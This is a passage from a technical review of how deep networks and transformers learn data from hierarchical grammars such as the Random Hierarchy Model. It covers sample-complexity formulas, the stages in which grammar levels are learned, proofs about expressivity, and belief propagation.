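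Networks with a single hidden layer did much worse. Even to bring the error below 70% of the random-guessing level, they needed examples in proportion to the total number of strings, which grows exponentially with string length. However, these experiments covered only grammars with L = s = 2, whose strings have four tokens. With n_c = m = v, such a grammar has v⁴ strings, while the formula for deep networks gives v³ examples. The exponential gap for longer strings is therefore an extrapolation from this difference between v⁴ and v³.

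Depth is also not enough if the hidden layers don't learn. In the "lazy" regime, a very wide network fits its training data while its weights barely move, so its hidden features barely change. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks in this regime on two-level grammars, again matching the network's structure to the tree. With little data, the lazy networks improved as fast as ordinary ones, since they can also use correlations between groups of tokens and the label. But their error never approached zero, even when the training set contained almost every string, because they could not build new features from those correlations and use them to learn the next level of the tree.

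### Measuring whether a layer ignores synonyms

To find out whether the successful networks really group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues introduced a measure called synonymic sensitivity. They take a string x and replace all its groups at one level with randomly chosen synonyms, which gives a string x′. They then compare how much a layer's activations f change with how much they differ between x and an unrelated string y:

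S = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|² / average of |f(x) − f(y)|².

A value of 0 means that exchanging synonyms does not change the layer's activations, and a value of 1 means that it changes them as much as substituting a different string does.

For the grammar in the worked example, the layers of a trained network follow the levels of the tree. From the second layer on, the network is insensitive to replacing a pair of tokens with a synonymous pair, such as aa with ab in the small grammar. From the third layer on, it is also insensitive to replacing synonymous pairs one level up, such as xy with zx, even though this changes the tokens below them. The output is also insensitive to replacing the pair just below the label with a synonymous one.

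The pattern starts at the second layer because a weighted sum of the tokens generally can't give all synonyms the same value and still give different latent symbols different values. In the small grammar, a weighted sum that gives synonyms equal values can separate x from y and z, but it gives y and z the same value.

As the training set grows, the sensitivities for all levels fall at about the same point, close to P*, and the test error falls with them. This agrees with the calculation that the lowest level needs the most data. By contrast, networks trained to predict the next token acquire the levels at different training set sizes.

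Any perfect classifier must give the same label when synonyms are exchanged, so low sensitivity to the exchange is expected at the output. Low sensitivity in the second layer is more informative, because a network that had memorized the strings would not be expected to represent aa and ab alike so early. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that the layer distinguishes different latent symbols, since a layer that merged x with y would also have low sensitivity. But a network that merged them that early could not classify the strings correctly.

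### Removing the correlations

If networks learn from correlations between groups of tokens and the label, they should fail when those correlations are missing. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with an uncorrelated version of the RHM. They kept the tree but chose the rules so that every group, at every level and position, occurs equally often with every label. Every share in the counting table would then be 1/n_c.

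The simplest case is parity, where the label indicates whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Its grammar replaces 0 with 00 or 11, and 1 with 01 or 10. A learner that looks at only one pair of tokens in a longer string learns nothing about the label, because the remaining tokens are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

On uncorrelated grammars with two- and three-level trees, deep convolutional networks that matched the tree had error close to that of random guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all strings. This was particularly true for vocabularies of more than two symbols. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) explains this failure for parity when training includes a little random noise. The gradient for a randomly chosen parity function is too small to detect through the noise.

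In this control, the network's layers match the levels of the tree just as well as before, so that match alone cannot explain the earlier success of deep networks. The uncorrelated grammars differ in that no small group of tokens gives a partial clue about the label.

### A proof for deep networks

The formula P* = n_c·m^L came from an approximate argument and experiments. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn an RHM from a number of examples that grows roughly as m^L.

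Training proceeds one layer at a time, starting from the tokens. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first group of symbols at its level, so its output for a group is approximately a list of the label's probabilities given that group. In the small grammar, the first layer would output (1/2, 1/2) for aa and ab, (0, 1) for bc and cb, and (1, 0) for ca and cc. These lists substitute for the names x, y and z, which the network never has to find. A fixed random transformation then makes different lists almost perpendicular to each other, so that the next layer can treat them as separate symbols. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that small errors in one layer don't grow out of control in the layers above.

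Ren and colleagues make several assumptions about the grammar and the network:

- The branching number s is known, so the network can group the tokens correctly from the start.
- Every level, including the labels, has the same number of symbols, and every symbol has m rules.
- No two symbols share a group, as in the original RHM.
- No permitted group is too rare in the first position.
- Groups that aren't synonyms differ enough in their label probabilities. For groups of tokens, the difference must be at least a constant times m^(−L/2), and the requirement increases by a factor of √m with each level up the tree.

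The last assumption excludes the uncorrelated grammars. Ren and colleagues proved that randomly drawn rules satisfy the conditions with high probability if the first token of each group remains evenly distributed and m, v and s grow in proportion to the logarithm of the string length.

The theorem's bound is much larger than P* for small grammars. Apart from constants, logarithms and factors for rare groups and weak signals, it is v²·m²·s·L·m^L. In the worked example, this product is about 12.6 million, close to the total number of strings, while the approximate formula gives 4,096. For long strings, the extra factors grow more slowly than any power of the length, so m^L dominates and the theorem confirms the growth rate given by the approximate formula, but it doesn't predict how many examples an experiment will need.

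The theorem's proof covers one layer and one position at a time, whereas the experiments use ordinary training, in which all layers change together and every position contributes. The proof also covers only deep networks, and it is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially many examples on the RHM.

Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, prove limits on what gradient descent can learn. They consider a tree of functions in which each function combines the outputs of those below it and the inputs at the bottom are independent of one another. An example is a majority vote among three groups, each of which decides its vote by a majority among three smaller groups, and so on. If none of the functions is close to linear, slightly corrupting the inputs makes the output almost unrelated to its original value, and the remaining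 correlation shrinks exponentially with the depth of the tree.

From this, Li and Mossel derive a lower bound on the computation needed to learn such functions with fully connected networks trained by a noisy form of gradient descent. The bound grows exponentially with the tree's depth, but only as a power of the number of inputs, because the depth is roughly the logarithm of that number. If the functions have no correlation with any single input, as in parity, the bound grows faster than any power. A majority vote correlates with each of its inputs, so the first bound applies to it. These bounds don't contradict the theorem of Ren and colleagues, which Li and Mossel place in a different regime, where the inputs are not independent and noise does less damage. That regime corresponds to dλ² above 1 in Mossel's earlier tree model.

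### When the tree varies

All these results assume that the groups of tokens are always in the same places. Parley and colleagues extended the counting argument to their varying-tree RHM, where the learner also has to find the groups.

The learning algorithm measures how strongly each pair of neighbouring tokens correlates with the label, averaged over all positions in the string. Some pairs are only parts of triples or straddle the boundary between two groups, but when the vocabulary is large, pairs that form complete groups have by far the strongest correlation. The algorithm therefore keeps the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold and clusters them by parent.

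Triples are harder because a triple can be correlated with the label just by containing a complete pair. The algorithm therefore subtracts the contribution of the pairs. If a triple's remaining correlation is strong enough, the algorithm assigns the triple to the cluster it matches best. It then marks every stretch of tokens that an inferred rule could have produced and repeats the process one level up. Some marks are spurious, but their effect becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows. Parley and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the rules when the vocabulary is very large and the correlations are known exactly.

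They then calculated how many examples are needed to measure the correlations. If p₂ is the probability that a symbol produces a pair, the requirement grows as

P* ≈ v·m₃·m₂^(L−1)·(2/p₂²)^(L−1).

This has the same form as n_c·m^L, with v labels, m₃ rules at the lowest level and m₂ rules at each level above. Only the lowest level contributes the larger number m₃, because the label's influence is easiest to detect along branches that use pairs until the last step. The final factor accounts for how rare these branches are. When pairs and triples are equally likely, it multiplies the number of examples needed by eight for every additional level. The total number of examples is still a power of the typical string length.

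Parley and colleagues used three levels of ambiguity to test the conjecture that neural networks need the same number of examples. They first trained convolutional networks on grammars with hardly any ambiguity, where a fraction f = 1/v of all possible pairs and triples is permitted. The number of examples needed should then grow as v², and the error curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided once the training set sizes were divided by the predicted P*. At f = 1/4 and L = 3, the predicted growth is v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the number needed by 32, and the curves again coincided. At f = 0.6 and f = 0.8, with L = 2, even the best classifier sometimes has to guess, and the networks' loss levelled off at the minimum calculated with the inside algorithm.

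The same scaling held for a transformer and for a specially designed network that has separate filters for pairs and triples and layers that mirror the table of the inside algorithm. At L = 3, the specially designed network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the convolutional network was in between. Building knowledge of the tree into a network thus reduced the number of examples needed but did not change how that number grew with the vocabulary.

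The transformer test was less demanding than the tests on convolutional networks because it used only f = 1/v, where each symbol has a single rule that produces a pair. This makes m₂ equal to 1, so the factor m₂^(L−1) is 1 at any depth, and the experiment can't show whether transformers follow this part of the formula. The best evidence for that factor is the v⁵ result, which comes from convolutional networks. Parley and colleagues don't derive their algorithm from gradient descent, and they leave open how a network would keep track of which stretches of tokens are adjacent.

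### What depth allows a network to represent

The results so far concern learning. Other papers examine whether a network of a given size could do the task at all if someone set its weights by hand. Even if such weights exist, training may not find them.

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) explicitly constructed transformers for grammars of limited depth in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*. For a grammar with L levels, the transformer has L blocks followed by 5L + 7 feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Each block moves up one level of the tree. Its attention heads, which pass information between positions, collect the symbols that belong to one group, and its feedforward part looks up their parent. The final feedforward layers work back down the tree to determine which tokens can come next.

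The size of the construction depends on the number of tree shapes (c), the most symbols a rule can produce (B) and the most rules at any level (M). Each of the final layers needs at most 4cBM² neurons. An RHM with six levels, s = 2, eight symbols per level and four rules per symbol has c = 1, B = 2 and M = 32. With eight labels, it generates more than 10^38 strings of 64 tokens. For this RHM, the construction uses six blocks and 37 feedforward layers of at most 8,192 neurons each.

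Nandakumar and colleagues point out that an earlier construction needed a number of layers proportional to the length of the sentence, which can be exponentially larger than the depth of the grammar. However, their own transformer only has to give almost no probability to tokens that can't come next, without matching the exact probabilities of the others. All the rules for a given symbol must also have the same length, which excludes the varying-tree RHM, and each block needs one attention head per tree shape. The theorem shows that their number of layers is enough, but not that fewer would fail.

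For grammars with unlimited recursion, a fixed number of layers may be too few. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) study in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* whether a transformer can decide if a string of any length is grammatical. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for every context-free grammar. The RHM avoids this limit because its trees have a fixed depth.

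Jerad and colleagues proved that transformers can recognize all context-free languages if they have looping and padding. Looping means running the same layers repeatedly, in this case a number of times that grows as the logarithm of the string length N. Padding means adding blank positions that serve as working memory. Few repetitions are enough because every tree has a node whose removal splits it into pieces of at most half the original size. The transformer can check the pieces in parallel, then split them again, and finish after about log N rounds.

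The memory requirement is much less practical. For an arbitrary grammar, the construction needs on the order of N⁶ padding positions, or a trillion for a string of 100 tokens, because it has to consider every way to divide every piece. If each string has at most one tree, N³ positions are enough, or about a million, although the number of repetitions then grows as (log N)². Parsing with this construction therefore needs more memory when the grammar is ambiguous, even if the rules are already known.

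Experiments in the same work show how far training can fall short of what a network can represent. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to recognize strings from several languages and reported the best accuracy from five runs. One task was to decide whether a logical formula, written with each operator after its inputs, is true. They had proved that a looped transformer can solve this task perfectly without padding, but trained looped transformers reached only 75%, compared with 67% for transformers with a fixed number of layers. Earlier theoretical work had shown that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognize palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, but the trained ones reached only 68%.

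The uncorrelated RHM separates the two questions even more clearly. Ren and colleagues describe weights that let a deep convolutional network correctly classify inputs from any unambiguous RHM by looking up the parent of each group one level at a time. These weights don't depend on correlations with the label, so they also exist for the uncorrelated grammars. Yet the networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on those grammars did hardly better than chance.

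Training can succeed without such correlations if the network is also told the hidden symbols. Ren and colleagues note that an unambiguous RHM is then easy to learn, because the rules can be read off directly. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) proves a much more general result of this kind for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Each training example has many labels. The simplest are simple functions of the input, and the others are simple functions of simpler labels, but the network isn't told which are which. When trained one layer at a time, the network can learn hierarchies whose required depth grows as a power of the problem's size. Earlier results of this type covered only hierarchies whose depth grows logarithmically, as in the RHM. Daniely suggests that human teachers help in this way when they give detailed labels,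 which reveal some of the intermediate steps in their reasoning.

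## In what order the levels are learned from next-token prediction

A language model gets no labels, so it can find latent symbols only through the tokens they help to predict. Suppose a network sees the first three tokens of a string from the small grammar and has to predict the fourth. If the third token is c and the network uses only that token, a, b and c are equally likely to come next. The first two tokens narrow the choice. After aac, the last token must be b, because aa comes from x, x is followed by x or y, and of these only y has a rule that starts with c. After bcc, the last token is a or c, because bc comes from y, and z always follows y.

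The loss measures how much of this a network has learned. If the network gives the correct token probability p, the loss for that string is −log₂ p bits, and researchers average it over many strings. A network that gives all three possible tokens equal probability has a loss of 1.58 bits. A network can reach at best 1.09 bits using only the third token of the context, and 0.75 bits using all three context tokens. A network that has learned only how the two tokens of a pair depend on each other therefore cannot get below 1.09 bits.

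### Why the nearest levels come first

The last token can do the work that the label did in classification. In the small grammar, synonymous opening pairs lead to the same last tokens with the same probabilities:

| First pair | Last token a | Last token b | Last token c | Hidden parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa or ab | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | x |
| bc or cb | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | y |
| ca or cc | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | z |

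Cagnetta and Wyart calculated how many examples a learner needs to make such comparisons in an RHM. They measured the correlation between two tokens by how much more or less often the tokens occur together than they would if they were independent. Its strength depends on the level ℓ of the tokens' lowest common ancestor. Its typical size is

√((1 − f)/(v³·m^(2ℓ−1))),

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of all possible groups that the rules use. Each additional level divides the correlation by m. By the same comparison of signal and noise as in classification, the correlation becomes visible when the number of training examples reaches about

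P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f).

Apart from the factor 1 − f, this is the number of ways the generator can produce the two tokens. It chooses one of v ancestors, one of m rules for that ancestor, and one of m rules on each of the two branches at every level below.

With P_ℓ examples, a network can use all the tokens below the last token's level-ℓ ancestor, which means the s^ℓ − 1 tokens just before it. The loss should therefore fall in steps. For a grammar with three levels, s = 2, 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, the formulas give these values:

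| Step | Preceding tokens used | Average number of possible last tokens | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 32 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 340 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million |

The network needs no latent symbols for the first step, since it only has to learn which tokens can complete a pair. For the second step, it can group pairs with the same parent, as in the table for the small grammar. For the third step, it can group pairs of those parents. Without latent symbols, it would have to memorize the grammar's approximately 67 million strings for the third step.

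In next-token prediction, the lowest level is the easiest to learn because it is the closest to the target, which is itself a token. The same level is the hardest to learn in classification, where the target is a label at the other end of the hierarchy.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar and on one with 11 rules per symbol. The loss fell in steps whose positions and heights agreed well qualitatively with the predictions. With a shorter context window, the loss fell through only the steps possible within that window and then levelled off, so the later steps depend on more distant tokens.

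Cagnetta and Wyart also checked whether convolutional networks represent the latent symbols. They either replaced a latent symbol with another, or kept the symbol and resampled the rule used to expand it. At around the predicted training set sizes, the relevant layers stopped responding to the change of rule but still responded to the change of symbol, as would be expected if they encode the latent symbol and ignore which rule expanded it. Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that gradient descent must learn this way.

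Other experiments show a similar order. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to identify the root or fill in masked tokens, using tree-structured data with an adjustable range of correlations. The networks learned longer-range correlations one level after another. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026), a model trained on a synthetic hierarchical grammar learned early which tokens could come next, but its internal representations reflected distances in the tree only after much more training. Its loss had two sharp dips, one for each change.

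The loss also falls in stages when the tree varies. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers on a three-level varying-tree RHM with eight symbols per level and f = 1/4. The test strings all came from a tree made entirely of triples, a shape that only about one in 8,000 training strings had. Parley could calculate the loss at each plateau from the grammar. How much data each stage needs is still unknown.

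Loss can also plateau when the data has no hierarchy. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. Solutions that use only some of those tokens are close to stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes, so training leaves them slowly. The test loss plateaued at values that matched the losses of predictors with shorter contexts. To link a plateau to a level of the tree, researchers therefore need to use the calculated losses or examine the network's representations.

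### Convolutional networks need less data for the higher levels

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with convolutional networks whose layers match the tree. From the second step on, their theory gives these requirements:

- Transformers: v·m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f) examples, as before
- Convolutional networks: v·m^(ℓ+1)/(1 − f) examples

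A transformer and a convolutional network need the same number of examples for the second step. In the grammar with 32 symbols and eight rules, the third step takes a transformer 1.4 million examples and a convolutional network about 175,000. If the tree had a fourth level, the next step would take the transformer 89 million examples and the convolutional network 1.4 million.

The convolutional network has an advantage because it applies the same filters at every position, and the RHM uses the same rules at every position on a level. Once the network can recognize the level-1 symbol nearest the last token, the one most strongly correlated with that token, it can recognize level-1 symbols everywhere. It can then correlate the last token with groups of level-1 symbols, which are closer to that token in the tree than groups of tokens are.

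The experiments used four-level grammars and a fresh batch of 128 strings at every training step, so the number of training steps is proportional to the number of examples. Each drop in the loss multiplies the excess over its limiting value by f. Since a transformer needs m² times as many examples for each new level, successive drops approximate a power law in which the excess falls as P^(log f/(2 log m)). A convolutional network needs only m times as many examples for each new level, which doubles the exponent. With 32 symbols and eight rules, halving the excess loss takes eight times as much data for a transformer but only 2.8 times as much for a convolutional network. The measured curves followed both predictions for several values of v and m.

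The convolutional networks were trained with plain gradient descent and the transformers with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. To rule out this difference as the cause of the transformers' slower learning, Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a transformer with plain gradient descent. It learned more slowly than with Adam by a constant factor, but its loss followed the same power law. They then tested networks with the local structure of convolutional networks but separate weights at each position. These learned as fast as the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformers' rate. The faster learning of higher levels therefore depended on reusing the same filters across positions, since building the tree's groups into the network was not enough to produce it.

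### Common and rare rules

All these grammars use their rules equally often. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) instead gives the k-th most common rule at one level a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)). With eight rules and a = 1, a symbol at that level uses its most common rule about 65% of the time and its rarest about 1% of the time.

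For unequal rules at the bottom level, the number of examples needed for the k-th rule at step ℓ, from the second step on, is

P_(ℓ,k) = v·m^(2ℓ−3)/((1 − f)·f_k·F),

where f_k is the rule's probability and F is the sum of the squares of all the rule probabilities. If all the rules are equally likely, f_k and F are both 1/m and the earlier formula returns. In the example with eight rules, the rarest rule needs 64 times as many examples as the most common one. Moving up a level also costs a factor of m² = 64, so the network should be learning the rarest rules for one step when it begins to learn the most common rules for the next. Unequal frequencies can therefore blur the boundaries between steps.

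Unequal rule frequencies don't change the overall rate of learning, because the training data needed still grows by a factor of m² with each level. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this with transformers on a four-level grammar, for rule distributions ranging from equal to completely concentrated on one rule. Only the first step in the learning curve changed shape, becoming a gradual decline proportional to P^(−a/(1+a)) as the network memorized common pairs before rare ones.

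In classification, the same change has a much larger effect. The sharp drop in error becomes a slow decline with exponent a/(1+a), because a single group produced by a rare rule can make the network misclassify the whole string. The tree still determines how much data the network needs before this decline begins, about v·m^(L−1) examples.

### Sparse grammars in one step

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found that networks don't always learn the levels one at a time. They compared dense and sparse grammars from the layered Random Language Model, in which a higher β concentrates the probability on fewer rules. Every string had four tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and they trained a two-layer transformer to predict the last one.

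They recorded two times for each grammar. The first was when the loss had fallen halfway from its starting value, ln V, to the lowest value possible using only the third token. The second was when it had fallen halfway from there to the lowest value possible using all three tokens. They fitted each time to a power of V, averaging over eight random grammars and networks for each vocabulary size.

| Grammar | Vocabulary sizes | Exponent for the first stage | Exponent for the second stage |
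|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, β = 1.2 | 12–64 (second stage 12–48) | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 3.04 ± 0.34 |
| Intermediate, β = 2 | 16–48 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 2.06 ± 0.37 |
| Sparse, β = 6 | 12–48 | 0.44 ± 0.03 (single step) | – |

In dense grammars, the number of training steps needed is proportional to V for the first stage and to V³ for the second. At V = 48, the plateau between them lasted until training had run roughly a thousand times as long as the first stage. In sparse grammars, the transformer learned to use all three tokens at once, in about √V steps. Relative to the first drop in loss, the first two tokens improved the prediction more in the sparse grammar than in the dense one, so the lack of a separate second stage was not due to their having little to add.

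The RHM formula suggests an explanation for the difference. Successive steps are a factor of m² apart, where m is the number of rules per symbol, so the gap shrinks with m and disappears at m = 1. A sparse grammar is close to that case, because when a symbol has only a few effective rules, nearly all its information reaches distant tokens. The RHM's exponents can't be applied to such a grammar, because the RHM has equally likely rules and no ambiguity.

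The exponents for the first stage and the single step do not depend on a hierarchy either. When Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta removed the upper level and trained transformers to predict the second token of a pair from the first, learning again took about V steps for dense grammars and √V for sparse ones. They derived both results for a simple model, a table with one score for each pair of tokens, trained with Adam.

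Adam roughly divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, so learning speed depends on the ratio of signal to noise. In a sparse grammar, only about one string in V has the first token that a given score concerns. This divides the average signal by V but the noise only by √V, so learning takes about √V steps. In a dense grammar, weaker correlations give a weaker signal, but the scores also need to change less. These two effects cancel, and the remaining noise makes learning take about V steps. Plain gradient descent would take about V steps for the sparse grammar and V² for the dense one, so the exponents depend on the training method as well as the grammar.

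The argument doesn't explain the V³ stage, the one that requires latent symbols. It also assumes small batches, which the transformer experiments on sparse grammars didn't use. The fits cover a narrow range of vocabulary sizes, and the exponent for the first dense stage rises to 1.45 when measured at the point where 10% of the drop remains instead of half.

Depth mattered only when transformers learned the levels in stages. At β = 2, two-layer transformers reached the best possible loss, but one-layer transformers stalled above it. At β = 6, one layer was enough. A network that performs perfectly on a sparse grammar may therefore have no separate layer in which to look for the intermediate symbols.

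### Components learned in parallel

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained very small transformers, with one to four layers, to predict every token, and found that the loss fell for all of a grammar's subgrammars at the same time rather than in stages. A subgrammar consists of everything that a given latent symbol can produce. In one of their grammars, every string contains three segments: a run of x's, an arithmetic expression, and a c between equal numbers of a's and b's.

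Schulz and colleagues proved that a model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum, is the sum of its excess losses on the subgrammars. This allows the model to learn the subgrammars in parallel but doesn't guarantee it, since the model could still reduce one term before the others. The researchers also proved that parallel learning follows if an update that improves the model on one subgrammar never makes it worse on another. They believe that their networks meet this condition, because even small transformers are large compared with such tiny grammars, but they haven't tested it.

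This result doesn't contradict the stepwise curves, because the setups differ. Schulz and colleagues note that their grammars allow recursion, unlike Cagnetta and Wyart's, and that their models predict every token rather than only the last. A model that predicts every token gets direct feedback on each segment, so it doesn't have to learn about one segment through its weak influence on another.

Their grammars also make the structure easier to detect, because most have special tokens that mark where a subgrammar begins and ends, even when subgrammars are nested. In the small grammar, this would be like printing "start of x" before every aa or ab. A network then doesn't have to infer x by comparing pairs, which is the task that separates the steps in the RHM.

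The measurements differ as well. The falling loss on a segment doesn't measure how much context the network uses, so each segment could still be learned in stages. Schulz and colleagues leave reconciling the two accounts to future work. A direct test would be to train a network to predict every token of an RHM string and track the loss at each position separately.

Some of their models also trained on a single subgrammar before moving to the full grammar. This could lower the final loss of two-layer transformers, even though they spent less time on the full grammar, but the benefit disappeared with four layers. A very small network therefore doesn't necessarily learn in the best order on its own.

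Recursion caused a different problem for a transformer that Schulz and colleagues trained on nested parentheses. On unusually long inputs, its predictions stayed accurate when the extra bracketed groups were side by side, but its error grew as more brackets were opened inside one another, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in every case. Such deep nesting is rare in the training data, so the average loss can be low despite these errors. Schulz and colleagues suspect that suitable weights exist but that gradient descent doesn't find them. The RHM can't reveal this weakness because its trees all have the same depth.

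### Predicting latent symbols instead of tokens

Higher levels require more data in the RHM because the target stays at the bottom of the tree. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies a learner whose target moves up the tree. The learner first groups tokens into level-1 symbols by predicting nearby tokens. It then predicts nearby level-1 symbols, uses those predictions to find the level-2 symbols, and so on. Each level is as easy to learn as the first because the distance between a group and its target is the same at every level.

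By their estimate, a network that predicts tokens needs about v·m^(L+1) examples to find all the latent symbols below the root, while one that predicts its own latent symbols needs about v·m³. With 16 symbols per level (v = 16), four rules per symbol (m = 4) and four levels (L = 4), the first needs about 16,000 examples and the second about 1,000. With seven levels, the first needs about a million, while the second still needs about 1,000.

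Korchinski and colleagues proved the v·m³ result, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that clusters groups by the symbols that occur near them. The proof requires that all permitted groups are about equally common and that different parents have clearly different surroundings. The proof doesn't cover the root labels, which no method can recover from unlabelled strings. In the small grammar, for example, the pairs xy, zx, yz and xx are all equally common, and nothing in the strings shows that xy and zx have the same label.

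They tested how the number of examples grows with m in three ways. If the theory is right, the fitted exponent should be 3.

- The clustering algorithm, on five-level grammars, gave 3.1 ± 0.3.
- A network built from a stack of modules, each of which predicts symbols and then clusters them, gave 2.9 on four-level grammars, with an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4. Between three and seven levels, the amount of data it needed did not change.
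- data2vec, an existing training method, gave 2.8 on four-level grammars, with a similar uncertainty.

In data2vec, a student network receives a string with some tokens masked, and a teacher network receives the whole string. The student learns to predict the teacher's activations at the masked positions, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Neither network is explicitly trained to find levels. Korchinski and colleagues argue that once the student has learned one level, the teacher's activations begin to include it, which gives the student a higher-level target. Their evidence is that the student came to represent synonyms alike at all three levels below the root after a number of examples proportional to v·m³. The fitted exponent of m is far from the 5 that token prediction would require in a four-level grammar. Their explanation assumes that gradient descent learns any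 correlation that stands out from the noise, so it is not a full proof for data2vec.

Transformers of the same size that predicted masked tokens followed the v·m^(L+1) rule. They needed more training data than data2vec but less than the transformers that predicted only the last token, for which the corresponding figure is v·m^(2L−1), or v·m⁷ with four levels. A possible reason is that masking provides targets throughout the string, so every group has a target close by in some of the training examples. A transformer could then learn to recognize level-1 symbols everywhere with only as much data as the easiest one requires, as a convolutional network does by reusing its filters.

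## Which algorithm the trained network carries out

Trained networks group synonyms and use latent symbols, but this doesn't show how they combine the symbols into a prediction. Hierarchical data make that easier to study because researchers can compute the best possible prediction exactly and check whether the network follows the same steps as that computation.

In principle, anyone who knows the grammar can list every derivation that fits the observed tokens and add up the probabilities, but this is infeasible with 10^38 strings rather than 16. Belief propagation is much faster because it uses the tree. Once the first latent symbol of a string is known, the tokens below it contain no further information about the rest of the string. One number for each possible symbol at the top of a subtree therefore summarizes all the evidence inside it. Belief propagation passes these lists of numbers,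 called messages, up the tree and then back down, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

### Belief propagation on a known tree

The upward message u(b) from a node is the probability of the observed tokens below it if the node's symbol is b. It combines the messages u₁, …, u_s from the node's children:

u(b) = Σ P(b → a₁…a_s) · u₁(a₁) · … · u_s(a_s),

where the sum covers all the rules for b. An observed token sends the value 1 for itself and 0 for every other token. An unseen token sends 1 for every possibility.

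The downward message d(a) to a node is the joint probability of the symbol a at that node and all the observed tokens outside its subtree. It combines the parent's own downward message with the upward messages from the node's siblings:

d(a) = Σ d_parent(b) · P(b → …a…) · (product of the siblings' upward messages).

This sum covers every parent symbol b and every rule that puts a in the right place. At the root, the downward message is the probability of each label before any tokens are known. The probability of a latent symbol given all the evidence is the product of its two messages, rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible symbols add up to one. For an unseen token, only the downward message is needed.

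Three messages are enough to derive the earlier result that b must follow aac in the small grammar:

| Message | Values |
|---|---|
| Up from the first pair, aa | x: 1/2, y: 0, z: 0 |
| Down to the second latent symbol | x: 1/8, y: 1/8, z: 0 |
| Down to the fourth token | a: 0, b: 1/16, c: 0 |

The first message gives x the value 1/2, because only x can produce aa and it does so half the time. The pairs xy, zx, yz and xx each have probability 1/4 at the top of the tree, and only xy and xx begin with x. The second latent symbol is therefore x or y, each with the value 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The third token, c, rules out x, which has no rule beginning with c. That leaves y, which becomes cb half the time, so b gets 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16 and the other tokens get 0. As a check, 1/16 is also the probability of the complete string aacb.

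The downward message is essential here. Based on the second pair alone, z would be twice as likely as y, because both of z's rules begin with c and only one of y's does. The evidence from the first pair rules out z.

The exact probabilities also give the lowest loss any network can reach, which is 0.75 bits for the last token in the small grammar. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses belief propagation to compute this lowest loss at every position of an RHM string.

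### The inside algorithm on an unknown tree

Belief propagation needs to know which tokens share a parent. When rules have different lengths, the inside algorithm considers every possible grouping. Each entry M(i, n, z) in its chart is the probability that the symbol z produces exactly the n tokens starting at position i. For rules that produce pairs, the formula is

M(i, n, z) = Σ P(z → ab) · M(i, k, a) · M(i + k, n − k, b),

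where the sum covers all the pairs ab and all the places k where the span could divide. Rules that produce triples add a similar sum with two dividing points.

Suppose that x in the small grammar had a third rule, aac, and used all three rules equally often. For the string aacb, the chart would have these nonzero entries above the token level:

| Span | Entry |
|---|---|
| aa | x: 1/3 |
| aac | x: 1/3 |
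| cb | y: 1/2 |
| aacb | label 1: 1/12 |

The entry for aac is a false match. It leaves b on its own, and no latent symbol produces a single token. The inside algorithm still fills in the entry because it uses only the tokens within the span. A second pass, the outside pass, works down from the root and calculates the probability of everything outside each span. This probability is zero for x over aac, so the product of the inside and outside values is also zero.

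The two passes together form the inside–outside algorithm, which reduces to belief propagation on a fixed tree. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to list the possible trees. In Parley's three-level grammar, for example, a string can have any of 1,872 tree shapes.

### Transformers built to run the algorithm

A transformer that reaches the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions as these algorithms, but it could calculate them differently. Researchers have offered several kinds of evidence that it uses similar steps. The weakest is a hand-built construction, which proves only that a transformer could run the algorithm. The evidence is stronger if the trained network's outputs match the algorithm's on unusual inputs, or if the algorithm's intermediate results appear in the expected layers. Intervening on those results can test whether the network uses them.

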